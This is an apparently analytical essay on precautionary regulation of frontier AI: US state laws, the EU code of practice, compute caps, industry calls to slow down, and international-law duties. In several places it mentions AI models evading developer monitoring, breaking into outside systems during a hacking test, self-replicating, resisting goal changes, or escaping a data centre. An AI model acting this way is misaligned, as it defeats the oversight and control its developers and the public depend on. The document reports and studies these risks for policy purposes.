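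SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, which include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover some of the risks missed by rules that apply only on release.

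California's law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. In July 2026, OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities, but apparently injured nobody, so the law probably did not require a report. A rule meant to provide early warning should cover near misses like this one, as aviation reporting systems do.

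The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required yearly independent audits. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law of March 2026 dropped both provisions and now closely follows California's. The amended law also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect in January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

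These laws do well on cost and review. Reports are cheap for companies of this size, and California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The laws do less well on non-discrimination. A company with revenue of $400 million does not have to publish a safety plan, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger rival's. Sparing small companies paperwork is an objective reason to treat them differently, but California's legislature acknowledged that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

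It is harder to say whether disclosure is proportional, since a report does not stop a dangerous system. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. On that view, the law is a first step, and later rules would have to provide most of the protection.

SB 53 does not name the precautionary principle, but one of its findings states that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, unless people develop it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". The word "foreseeable" in the main definition fits prevention better than precaution, because a company could argue that a risk is not foreseeable if science has not confirmed it.

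### Independent audits

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of whether AI companies follow their published plans when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have drafted a bill to have the federal government license and oversee auditors, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

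The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before it was signed, would require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted documents, though the developer could insist that they stay on its premises. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

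Under that text, auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, which largely means checking whether it has followed its own safety plan. An audit could catch a company that promised to isolate its dangerous tests but didn't, though probably not one that promised very little. The Nimrod review found that people can complete safety paperwork without making an aircraft safe, and a compliance audit has the same limitation.

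Audits do best on consistency with existing regulation, since governments have long required outside audits of company accounts. But financial auditors work to detailed common standards, and no comparable standard exists for the safety of frontier models. Until one does, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same developer.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

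Independent experts drafted that chapter for the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces it. In its seventh recital, headed "Precautionary Principle", signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess fully because data are missing or poor. The recital's one practical conclusion is that, when companies identify risks, they should consider how fast models are improving and spreading, not only what their present models have done. But the recital contains no rule about when to stop, and under another recital, measures should be proportionate to the risk.

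The code is more demanding on loss of control, one of four risks that signatories must always examine, even if a model has shown no sign of it. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code lists deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible sources of loss of control.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the model's risks, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For loss of control, the signatory must define levels of risk by measurable abilities, including at least one level the model has not reached. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must justify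 that finding to the EU's AI Office.

As written, this is close to a strong version of the precautionary principle, because the company carries the burden of proof and may have to stop development as well as sales. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a less cautious company could proceed with a model that a more cautious one would hold back, even if both had signed the same code. The AI Office can question a company's reasons, but the code sets no common limit for it to enforce.

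The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these requirements. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's, might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Many would no longer be near the frontier, so the EU rule could burden companies whose models add little danger. The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold and consider measures of models' abilities as well as computing power.

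### Replacing agents with a "Scientist AI"

Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" without goals of its own closely parallels the Commission's advice to look for safer substitutes. He and his colleagues set it out in the same 2025 paper that invokes the precautionary principle, and that year he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

A Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the data, and the other would answer questions by combining the predictions of those theories. Today's language models learn largely by imitating what people write. A Scientist AI would instead treat a person's statement as something to explain, so that "someone said this drug is safe" would not count as "this drug is safe". It would also keep several theories when more than one fit the data.

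People could use it to check the actions of an ordinary AI agent. If *T* stands for a theory, the estimated chance that an action causes harm is:

*P*(harm | action, data) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> *P*(*T* | data) × *P*(harm | action, *T*)

Suppose one theory has a 95 percent chance of being right and predicts no harm, while another has a 5 percent chance of being right and predicts a 40 percent chance of harm. The combined estimate of the chance of harm is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percent. If people had set the limit at 1 in 1,000, the system would block the action, whereas a system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it. Combining the theories builds in a kind of precaution, because a plausible danger counts before anyone has confirmed it.

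The system will wrongly estimate a low risk if none of its theories includes the real danger. Somebody could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Bengio's design therefore needs rules about who may use the system and how. A Scientist AI would also have to compete with agents that companies can sell as workers, although companies could keep part of those agents' value by using the Scientist AI as a check on them.

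If the design works, it could be more proportional than a ban, because people would keep much of AI's benefit to science and medicine. The design is still mainly a research programme, so governments cannot yet require companies to switch to it. Governments can fund the research, and the Commission counts funding research as a form of precautionary action.

### Moratoria, computing caps and draft treaties

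The Council of Europe opened an international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The article requires each government to consider a halt but lets it decide whether one is needed. The ground for a halt is incompatibility with human rights, not scientific uncertainty, much as the cloning texts rest on dignity. The article refers to "uses", while most people who fear loss of control want to restrict the building of certain systems. The convention largely excludes research and development on systems not yet made available, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence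 entirely. It does not name the precautionary principle.

Other proposals would cap the computing power developers may use. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, suggested a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running one. He included the second limit because a trained model can become more powerful if people run it faster or run many copies together.

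Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one, so it would be hard to break the ban with a small hidden cluster.

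The draft treaty's cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's and roughly a twentieth of the computing power that outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The institute's researchers want such a low limit because methods keep improving, and a cap that prevents a dangerous system today may not prevent one in five years. For the same reason, they want to restrict research into more efficient training. This restriction is the hardest part of the draft to justify or enforce, since much of that research is ordinary computer science and needs few chips.

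Verification would probably start with the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could find the big data centres that house them. Checking what the chips are doing would be harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a full account of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the saved records.

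Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret training run used 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But sampling works only on chips the inspectors know about, and only if nobody has tampered with the records. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. They found that many of the necessary technologies still had to be built or tested under pressure.

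Under the Commission's tests, a halt is justified only if milder measures cannot provide the level of protection a government has chosen. Superintelligence plausibly meets that condition, because no developer could currently make a convincing case that such a system was safe. It is much less plausible that every model above 10<sup>24</sup> operations meets it, since people have used many models above that threshold for years without losing control of them. A treaty that only froze progress would also fail the test of review because it would give the halt no way to end, but one that funded safety research and set conditions for lifting the cap could pass.

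The table shows which measures refer to the principle by name, and where each has most difficulty with the Commission's tests.

| Measure | Names the principle? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but a finding refers to "reasonable precaution" | Non-discrimination: large developers have more duties than smaller ones with similar models |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | Proportionality: it no longer bars unreasonably risky deployment |
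| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Proportionality: auditors check compliance more than safety |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in a recital | Non-discrimination: each company sets its own limit |
| Scientist AI | Yes, in the paper proposing it | Costs and benefits: nobody knows how well it could replace agents |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 16(4) | No | Proportionality: it requires only an assessment |
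| Cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Not an adopted text | Proportionality: it covers many models that people already control |

### The calls to slow down in late 2026

Until 2026, most demands for a slowdown came from outside the leading companies, including the pause letter of 2023 and the superintelligence statement of 2025. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of its publication.

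Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This is one executive's forecast, and the incidents of July 2026 do not establish it. But Amodei has access to unreleased models, and his warning deserves more attention than a boast about those models would, because it could hurt his company's sales.

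Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted AI companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he wrote, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Anthropic promised to give such evaluators permanent access like an employee's, whatever other companies did. Amodei also asked for common safety standards among democratic governments and for negotiations with authoritarian states, including China.

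In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he now considers the situation "totally different", since current systems give much more evidence of how they fail. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could reduce the risk substantially if researchers use it well. Bostrom's model supports waiting about that long when the risk is substantial and safety research lowers it quickly.

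Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In July he had proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of AI that automates AI research.

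These statements require little sacrifice until somebody acts on them. They included a commitment to give evaluators access, but none of the leaders committed to a particular delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors might punish a company that slowed down. It is also unclear whether American competition law would allow rivals to agree on a pace. A government could permit such an agreement, but Amodei complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions moved too slowly for AI.

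President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", though he accepted that there could be some guardrails (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September, in a call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, he called the warnings "a hoax". His administration had introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models in early August, but NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that its terms remained unclear.

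Trump gave no evidence that the feared events would not happen. His point about China is more serious, because a careless rival could take the lead, but it assumes the winner could control what it built.

David Sacks, a technology investor who used to advise Trump on AI, criticised Amodei's call more sharply, saying it smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to get rules that hold back newer rivals. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes him as saying that companies worried about their unreleased models should slow down without asking anyone's permission. He added that they had selfish reasons to do so, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

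The Commission's non-discrimination test can help check the charge of capture. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would mostly burden the companies now calling for it, whereas expensive licences for every developer would protect them from competition. Even if Amodei's motives were selfish, his warning could still be true. Sacks is right that each company can slow down alone, but a company that expects its rivals to carry on may gain little safety by doing so, which is why Amodei asked for common standards.

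Other governments have been more willing to act, but their commitments are mostly general. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. The Paris promises are among the milder measures, like the disclosure laws and audits. Guterres's framework could include stronger measures if governments agreed on them.

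### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody predicted, rather than restrict AI development. They reject nonproliferation, which limits who may build or possess powerful AI, because they expect it to be hard to enforce as the necessary knowledge spreads and costs fall. Such limits would also leave a few companies in charge of systems that everyone depended on, so one flaw could do damage everywhere.

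Phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords, illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. A developer can train a model to refuse to write such messages, but without context the model may see only an ordinary email to a colleague, and criminals can switch to another model. Email filters and better login systems protect people regardless of who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would handle AI systems that misbehave in a similar way, by limiting what each system can reach, monitoring it, and installing controls that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

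They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Here they agree with much of what California has done and with the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. They disagree with supporters of restriction about competition and the open release of models, both of which they favour because defenders also benefit from capable AI.

Resilience does very well on four of the Commission's tests. It costs little compared with a halt, treats developers alike, resembles what governments do about floods and epidemics, and is easy to adjust. Proportionality is harder to satisfy, because stronger defences help people recover from a damaging accident but not from extinction, and a system that can get around one kind of monitoring might get around several.

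Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, replied to the essay in July 2025. They argued that people were already adopting AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it, so defences that depend on slow, careful adoption might arrive late. They also objected to giving speculative risks a lower priority, since governments often have to prepare for dangers before they can measure them. The first objection is partly a prediction about speed, and the July 2026 incidents give it some support. In those incidents, two companies with unusual expertise gave models opportunities to attack outside systems before the companies' monitoring was ready.

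The dispute has since narrowed. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that transparency and audits are worthwhile. They also agreed that if developers soon built AI able to do nearly everything people can, it would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about how likely developers were to build such AI soon.

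Governments can combine resilience with a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance of a recoverable accident that costs 1,000 units and a 0.5 percent chance of an unrecoverable one that costs 10,000. Each adds 50 to the expected loss. Defences that cost 5 and reduce the damage from the recoverable accident by 80 percent save 40, for a net gain of 35. A delay that costs 20 and halves the chance of each accident saves 50, for a net gain of 30. Resilience is the better choice if the government can pick only one. But once the defences are in place, the remaining expected loss is 60, and the delay would still save 30 at a cost of 20, for a further net gain of 10.

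## Whether international law obliges states to act on AI risk

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Court rulings support a narrower duty to investigate plausible dangers and not disregard them. Hardly any court could enforce even this narrower duty against the United States or China, where most frontier AI companies are based.

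The argument has five premises:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It applies to dangerous technologies and public health as well as the environment.
3. The threat from AI is serious enough for the principle to apply.
4. The principle requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life, which states must actively protect, turns this into a duty to regulate AI.

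Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the regulation should take.

### The legal status of precaution

States can acquire legal duties from treaties, customary international law, or general principles of law. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and regard it as law. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not name the precautionary principle, so the argument that this principle obliges states to act on AI risk must rest on custom or a general principle of law.

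Two World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes raised the question of whether precaution is customary international law, but neither settled it. In the first, the United States and Canada challenged the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU argued that precaution was already customary law, while the United States called it an approach rather than a principle. In its 1998 *Hormones* report, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide, adding that outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", as Druzin and colleagues quote it. In the 2006 *Biotech* dispute, over European delays in approving genetically modified crops, a WTO panel also left the question open. It noted that no international court had yet authoritatively ruled that precaution was general or customary law.

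The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in 2011, when its Seabed Disputes Chamber advised on the duties of states that sponsor a company to mine the deep seabed. The judges saw "a trend towards making" the precautionary approach "part of customary international law", which implies that this process was not yet complete. They did not need to rely on custom, because the International Seabed Authority's regulations already required precaution.

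In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states "must apply the precautionary approach" when they regulate marine pollution from greenhouse gases, in an advisory opinion requested by a group of small island states. The tribunal was interpreting the Law of the Sea Convention, which defines pollution to include substances likely to cause harm, so the opinion does not establish a general rule for other dangers.

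The most authoritative ruling came after Druzin's article. Vanuatu, whose ambassador had argued for precaution in 1991, led a campaign for the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. In the text published by the United Nations, it made four main points about precaution:

- Precaution is one of several "guiding principles for the interpretation and application" of the most relevant legal rules.
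- Within the climate treaties, these principles "do not constitute standalone obligations".
- States should not delay preventive action because the science is uncertain.
- Precaution is part of due diligence, and it guides states, "where applicable", in deciding how much care to take.

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm from activities under its control. Whether a state has met this duty depends on the care it took, not on whether harm occurred.

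The court recognised two duties as custom, to prevent significant harm to the environment and to co-operate in protecting it, but listed precaution separately. It still gave precaution more standing than the "polluter pays" principle, which it left out of the applicable law. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary by a UN information centre, says that the precautionary principle "applies in full", which is stronger than the court's own wording.

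The first premise is therefore partly right. Precaution has a recognised place in international law, but mainly as a guide to applying other rules. For climate change, it guides how the customary duty to prevent environmental harm is applied. Applying precaution to AI likewise requires a rule that covers AI.

A claim based on custom alone would also be harder to make against the United States. A state that consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming can avoid being bound by it. American governments have long denied that precaution is customary law, so they would have a strong argument that any such rule did not apply to the United States.

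### Beyond the environment

The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in a 2007 article that the principle's reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment". Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this view in a footnote, but elsewhere cite the same article to support the claim that states must take effective and proportional action despite scientific uncertainty. The passage they cite concerns environmental harm, so it does not help establish a similar duty for AI.

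Public health offers some support for applying the precautionary principle to AI. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology contain precautionary provisions, and the WTO's agreement on food safety lets a government act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Philippe Sands, Jacqueline Peel and their co-authors conclude in a leading textbook that the principle has a role outside environmental law. States have accepted precaution in several fields, but each treaty covers only its own subject.

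The EU courts have extended the precautionary principle furthest. In *Artegodan* (2002), drug companies challenged a European Commission decision to withdraw approval from several appetite suppressants. The court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that requires authorities to prevent potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put these interests ahead of economic ones. The companies still won, partly because the Commission had no new scientific data to justify changing its assessment. *Artegodan* therefore supports a broad duty of precaution, but judges may still ask what evidence prompted the authorities to act.

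In *Pillbox 38* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice upheld EU rules on electronic cigarettes. It said that lawmakers had to act once they became aware of "serious scientific information" alleging potential health risks from a fairly new product. A lawyer could make a good argument that this reasoning applies to advanced AI. But EU law binds the EU's institutions and member states, and it cannot oblige the United States or China to act.

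Druzin and colleagues also point out that environmental law has always aimed to protect people. The first principle of the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of concern, and the Stockholm Declaration connects the environment with the right to life. This is a good reason for states to extend precaution to a technology that might kill everyone, but weaker evidence that they have done so, since Principle 15 refers only to environmental degradation.

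An older rule might fill part of the gap. A state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. It held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. In 2025, the court traced the environmental duty back to the same case, although that case was not about the environment.

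International law obliges states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If an AI system escaped from an American data centre and disabled hospitals in Canada, Canada could argue that the United States had known of the danger and failed to control it. But "knowingly" more clearly describes a government that ignores an escape it has discovered than one that permits a risky training run. States also disagree about how far the duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included a similar rule among its voluntary norms for cyberspace.

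### The evidence that triggers a duty

Druzin and colleagues think that AI meets the threshold of serious or irreversible damage because so many leading experts are alarmed. The Seabed Disputes Chamber instead used a test based on evidence, which the International Court of Justice adopted in 2025. Under this test, a state breaches its duty of due diligence if it disregards risks for which there are "plausible indications".

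A damaging but recoverable loss of control would probably meet that test, but it is less clear that extinction would. The *Hormones* case shows how a court might treat indirect evidence. The EU had general studies suggesting that the hormones could cause cancer, but the Appellate Body wanted evidence about residues in meat from treated cattle. It ruled against the EU's ban because the EU had not based the ban on a suitable risk assessment. That requirement comes from the food safety agreement and would not automatically apply to AI, but another court could ask whether experiments on today's models reveal much about superintelligence.

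How much care a state must take also depends on the strength of the evidence. In the United Nations text, the International Court of Justice calls the standard for protecting the climate "stringent" because the risk is "indisputably established". The risk of human extinction from AI is not established to that degree. A court could still require precautions against it, but would have less reason to demand costly ones.

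### A duty to act and a defence for acting

The fourth premise relies on a stronger form of precaution than many of the rulings support. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states "are required" to take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm. The court used weaker wording for cases where the science is uncertain, saying that states "should" not refrain from or delay preventive action. But it also said that a state that disregards plausible risks fails in its duty of due diligence.

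A government therefore has to act on a plausible environmental danger, but it has considerable freedom to decide how. The court said that due diligence includes assessing risks, taking account of current science, enforcing the rules and, where appropriate, warning other states. It expected richer and more technically capable states to do more. If the same standard applied to AI, a government that had assessed frontier models and required reports of serious incidents would have a reasonable defence even if it rejected a moratorium.

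The American government would be harder to defend, because President Trump's dismissal of the AI warnings as a hoax looks like disregard. But his administration has introduced a voluntary security review and agreed to a safety channel with China. A judge would probably consider everything the government had done, not just that one remark.

The duty may also include co-operation. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, Ireland tried to stop a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The law of the sea tribunal did not halt the plant, but it ordered the two governments, on grounds of "prudence and caution", to exchange information about the plant's risks and consult on how to deal with them. In 2025 the International Court of Justice said that states need not conclude new climate treaties, but must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. Applied to AI, this reasoning would support talks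 between governments and warnings about escaped systems more readily than a compulsory worldwide halt.

A state can also use precaution as a defence when another government or a company challenges a restriction it chose to impose. The jurist James Crawford, later a judge on the International Court of Justice, described a reading of the principle in which it justifies precautionary regulation but does not require it. Much of the case law that Druzin and colleagues discuss involves this defensive use.

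In the 2001 *Asbestos* case, the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos that Canada had challenged, and said that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise allowed protective measures before the seriousness of a risk is fully apparent.

A country that barred a frontier model for fear of losing control of it could use similar arguments if the exporting country complained. It would have to show that the measure was not disguised protectionism, but not that most experts shared its fears or that international law obliged it to act. The precautionary principle therefore offers stronger legal support to governments that choose to act than to attempts to compel those that do not.

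### The right to life

Unlike the precautionary principle in the other arguments, human rights law provides a binding rule that is not limited to the environment. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone from arbitrary deprivation of life and requires states to protect people from threats by others. Druzin and colleagues accept that international human rights law places no direct obligations on companies, but under this duty a government can breach the right to life by failing to regulate a private AI laboratory.

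The UN Human Rights Committee, whose independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, explained the covenant's duty to protect life in a general comment in 2018. It said that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies as a result. The committee endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. It also addressed one use of AI, saying that states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human judgement unless it has been established that their use would respect the right to life. General comments are influential but not binding, and this one does not mention extinction by AI.

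The committee's decisions have been more cautious. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a group of Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. The committee did find that Australia had violated other rights, but the majority found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from a superintelligence that may be years away.

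The European Court of Human Rights has two lines of cases on threats to life. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned police protection from a violent individual, it asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". In cases about dangerous activities it has demanded more, requiring governments to set rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, a duty that would suit frontier AI well.

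Those cases involved much less uncertainty, though. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier. The court required the state to prevent a known hazard, so the case gives limited support to a duty to act against an unproven one.

*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) involved scientific doubt. In January 2000, a dam at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare broke and released water contaminated with cyanide. A man who lived nearby with his son complained that the plant had endangered them and worsened the son's asthma. The court found that they had not proved the link with the asthma. It still ruled against Romania because the authorities had not properly assessed the plant's risks or informed the public, and it invoked the precautionary principle in its reasoning.

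The court decided *Tătar* under the right to private and family life, not the right to life, so the case supports the fifth premise only indirectly. It is more useful for identifying what a government should do under uncertainty. By analogy, a state that hosted a frontier laboratory would have to examine the risks and tell the public about them, but not necessarily close the laboratory.

A stronger precedent is *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (January 2025), which directly connects precaution with the right to life. The case concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life and held, in line with a precautionary approach, that doubt about how the pollution had affected each applicant did not remove Italy's duty to protect them. But Italy had known about the general danger for many years, and the uncertainty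 was about its effects on particular people.

These cases support a good argument that states must investigate and supervise dangerous AI development. They give less support for a court-ordered ban on superintelligence, because judges usually let governments choose how to meet their obligations.

### The UN human rights chief's statements

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. He called for independent verification, and for countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines.

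Türk did not explain in the speech how AI might threaten humanity. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* reports that a spokeswoman later referred to failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Such failures would be very serious, but people could recover from most of them.

Türk gave more detail in an open letter a week later. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). ANI's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that he said all human rights were at risk, including the right to life, and asked companies to carry out human rights due diligence under common safety standards. This process, in which a company looks for harm it may do to people and tries to prevent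 it, differs from the due diligence that international law requires of states. Türk also wanted the host countries to co-ordinate their rules so that they would not compete by weakening them, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*.

Türk's statements do not bind states. The General Assembly created his post in 1993 to promote and protect human rights, and gave the High Commissioner no power to make law or issue orders to states. Customary international law requires evidence of what states themselves do and regard as law, and his speeches are not evidence of either. When he calls for agreed red lines, he also treats them as something governments have yet to create.

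The statements could still matter in court, because both the Human Rights Committee and the European Court ask what a government could have foreseen. After a public warning from the UN's most senior human rights official, a government would find it harder to claim that it had not been told of the danger. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, his office had also published a report in June 2026 on states' human rights obligations throughout the life of an AI system. Judges may consult such a report, but they would also want scientific evidence.

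### Who could bring a claim

Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it already has courts and monitoring bodies that accept complaints. But few of these courts and bodies can hear a case against the countries that matter most for frontier AI.

| Forum | Who could start a case | Against whom | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, in a dispute | A state | A state that has accepted its jurisdiction | Give a binding judgment and urgent interim orders |
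| International Court of Justice, advisory opinion | The UN General Assembly, among others | Nobody in particular | Explain the law without binding states |
| UN Human Rights Committee | A person who claims to be a victim | A state that allows such complaints | Find a violation and recommend a remedy |
| European Court of Human Rights | A victim, or sometimes an association | One of the Council of Europe's 46 members | Give a binding judgment and award compensation |
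| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | A person or group | A state in the Americas, including the United States | Recommend changes |
| National courts | Depends on national law | Usually their own government | Order the government to act, where national law allows |

The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. Another government could sue either country there only if that country agreed or a treaty allowed it. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not accept individual complaints under it. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

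The court's climate opinion leaves this obstacle in place. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the opinion described the climate duties as owed to the international community as a whole. So a state can object to a breach even if it has not suffered special damage. If AI duties had the same character, Vanuatu could complain about a laboratory in California. But the right to complain does not give a court jurisdiction, so Vanuatu would still need American consent.

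Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, is a more realistic defendant because it is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. A British resident could argue that the government had failed to supervise a dangerous laboratory, but would first have to try the British courts. The applicant would also have to qualify as a victim, which is difficult when a danger threatens everyone equally. In April 2024 the European Court accepted a climate case from an association of older Swiss women but rejected the claims of the individual women who had applied alongside it.

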